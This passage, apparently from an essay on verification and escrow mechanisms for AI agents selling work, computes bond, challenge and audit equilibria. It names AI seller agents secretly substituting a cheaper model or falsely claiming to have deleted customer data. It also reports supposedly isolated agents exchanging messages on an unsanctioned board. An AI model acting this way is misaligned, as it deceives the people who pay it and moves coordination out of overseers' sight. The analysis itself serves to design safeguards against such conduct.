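Sun and colleagues chose these cases to expose faults, so the counts aren't failure rates. The escrow code was the same in all three versions. In the first, it correctly paid whenever the evaluator approved, but the evaluator's approval was little evidence that the work was good. In the second, a seller of good work could still go unpaid if the evaluator never ran the check.

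### A buyer who can't tell

The calculation with the bond assumes that the buyer knows which model wrote the answers, but a real buyer may see only 1,000 plausible answers. If the buyer expects every seller to be honest, challenging wastes $2, so it never challenges. The seller can then use the substitute safely and earn $9 instead of $4. If the buyer instead expects every seller to cheat, it always challenges, and cheating no longer pays.

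In the only equilibrium, the seller sometimes cheats and the buyer sometimes challenges. If the bond is *B* dollars and the escrow keeps $2 of it after a successful challenge, the seller cheats with probability 2/(10 + *B*) and the buyer challenges with probability 5/(10 + *B*).

| Bond | Seller cheats | Buyer challenges | Cheating goes unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% of orders | 25% of orders | 7.5% of orders |
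| $40 | 4% | 10% | 3.6% |
| $90 | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |

A larger bond makes cheating rarer but can't eliminate it, because if nobody cheated, the buyer would have no reason to challenge. The rules therefore don't fully implement the goal, even though the proof is perfect and the escrow always follows the rules. Banerjee and Chen's condition, No Perfect Deceptions, doesn't solve this problem, because their results don't cover a fact that only the seller knows.

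### Random audits and outside checkers

Defenders of attestation can reply that nobody needs to know the truth if the escrow program requires proof at random. Suppose it audits 30 per cent of orders and reimburses honest sellers for the $2 proof. With a $10 bond, a seller that uses the substitute earns $9 70 per cent of the time and loses $11 otherwise, for an average gain of $3. An honest seller earns $4 every time. Only the seller now has a choice to make, so its expectations about the buyer cannot create a second equilibrium.

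The audits cost 60 cents per order on average, compared with $2 for proving a sample every time. With a $90 bond, auditing 6 per cent of orders would be enough, at a cost of 12 cents per order. The program must keep auditing even when every seller is honest, though a human planner would be tempted to stop. The seller must also be unable to predict or influence which orders the program picks.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) proves that its mechanism has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which all agents tell the truth and the planner checks nobody. The planner grades agents on their competence and already knows how many are at each level, but not which agents they are. If more agents claim a level than she expects, she tests those who claim it. This is a full-implementation result with verification, but it doesn't cover attestations by AI agents, and a buyer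 of model answers would rarely know in advance how many sellers had used the agreed model.

An outside checker could also replace the buyer as challenger. If the model's weights are public, the checker can run it on seven of the answers for about 4 cents and compare the results. This doesn't work if the weights are secret, and small numerical differences between machines can change even an honest answer. A checker paid only for catching cheats also faces the buyer's problem, because checking earns nothing when nobody cheats. Someone would have to pay for each check, whatever it found, and make sure the checker did the work.

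Using several AI checkers may help less than it seems. Sun and colleagues note that the checkers can share models, prompts or sources and so make the same mistakes, and that a seller's wording can sway their judgement. Anchuri and colleagues propose buying the answers from two companies and comparing them, which works only if at least one company is honest.

Separating agents does not guarantee that they won't make side agreements. In August 2026, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

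### A claim to have deleted data

Suppose the buyer's agent also sent confidential customer records, and the seller's agent claims to have deleted them after finishing the job. An empty disk doesn't rule out a backup, so if nobody has any other evidence, paying only sellers that delete the records isn't a measurable goal. The seller wants the money whether or not it deleted the records, so no mechanism can achieve this goal. A bond and random audits don't help, because an honest seller couldn't produce the proof required in an audit and would lose its bond just as a dishonest one would.

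A seller that kept the records could prove it by producing them, just as the defendant could produce the scan. The goal would then be measurable, and a challenge mechanism could offer the seller a small reward for handing over its copy. But the buyer would have to know that the copy existed. Random audits can't replace this knowledge, because a seller with a hidden copy can respond the same way as a seller with none, by presenting nothing. Even a seller that handed over a copy might have another.
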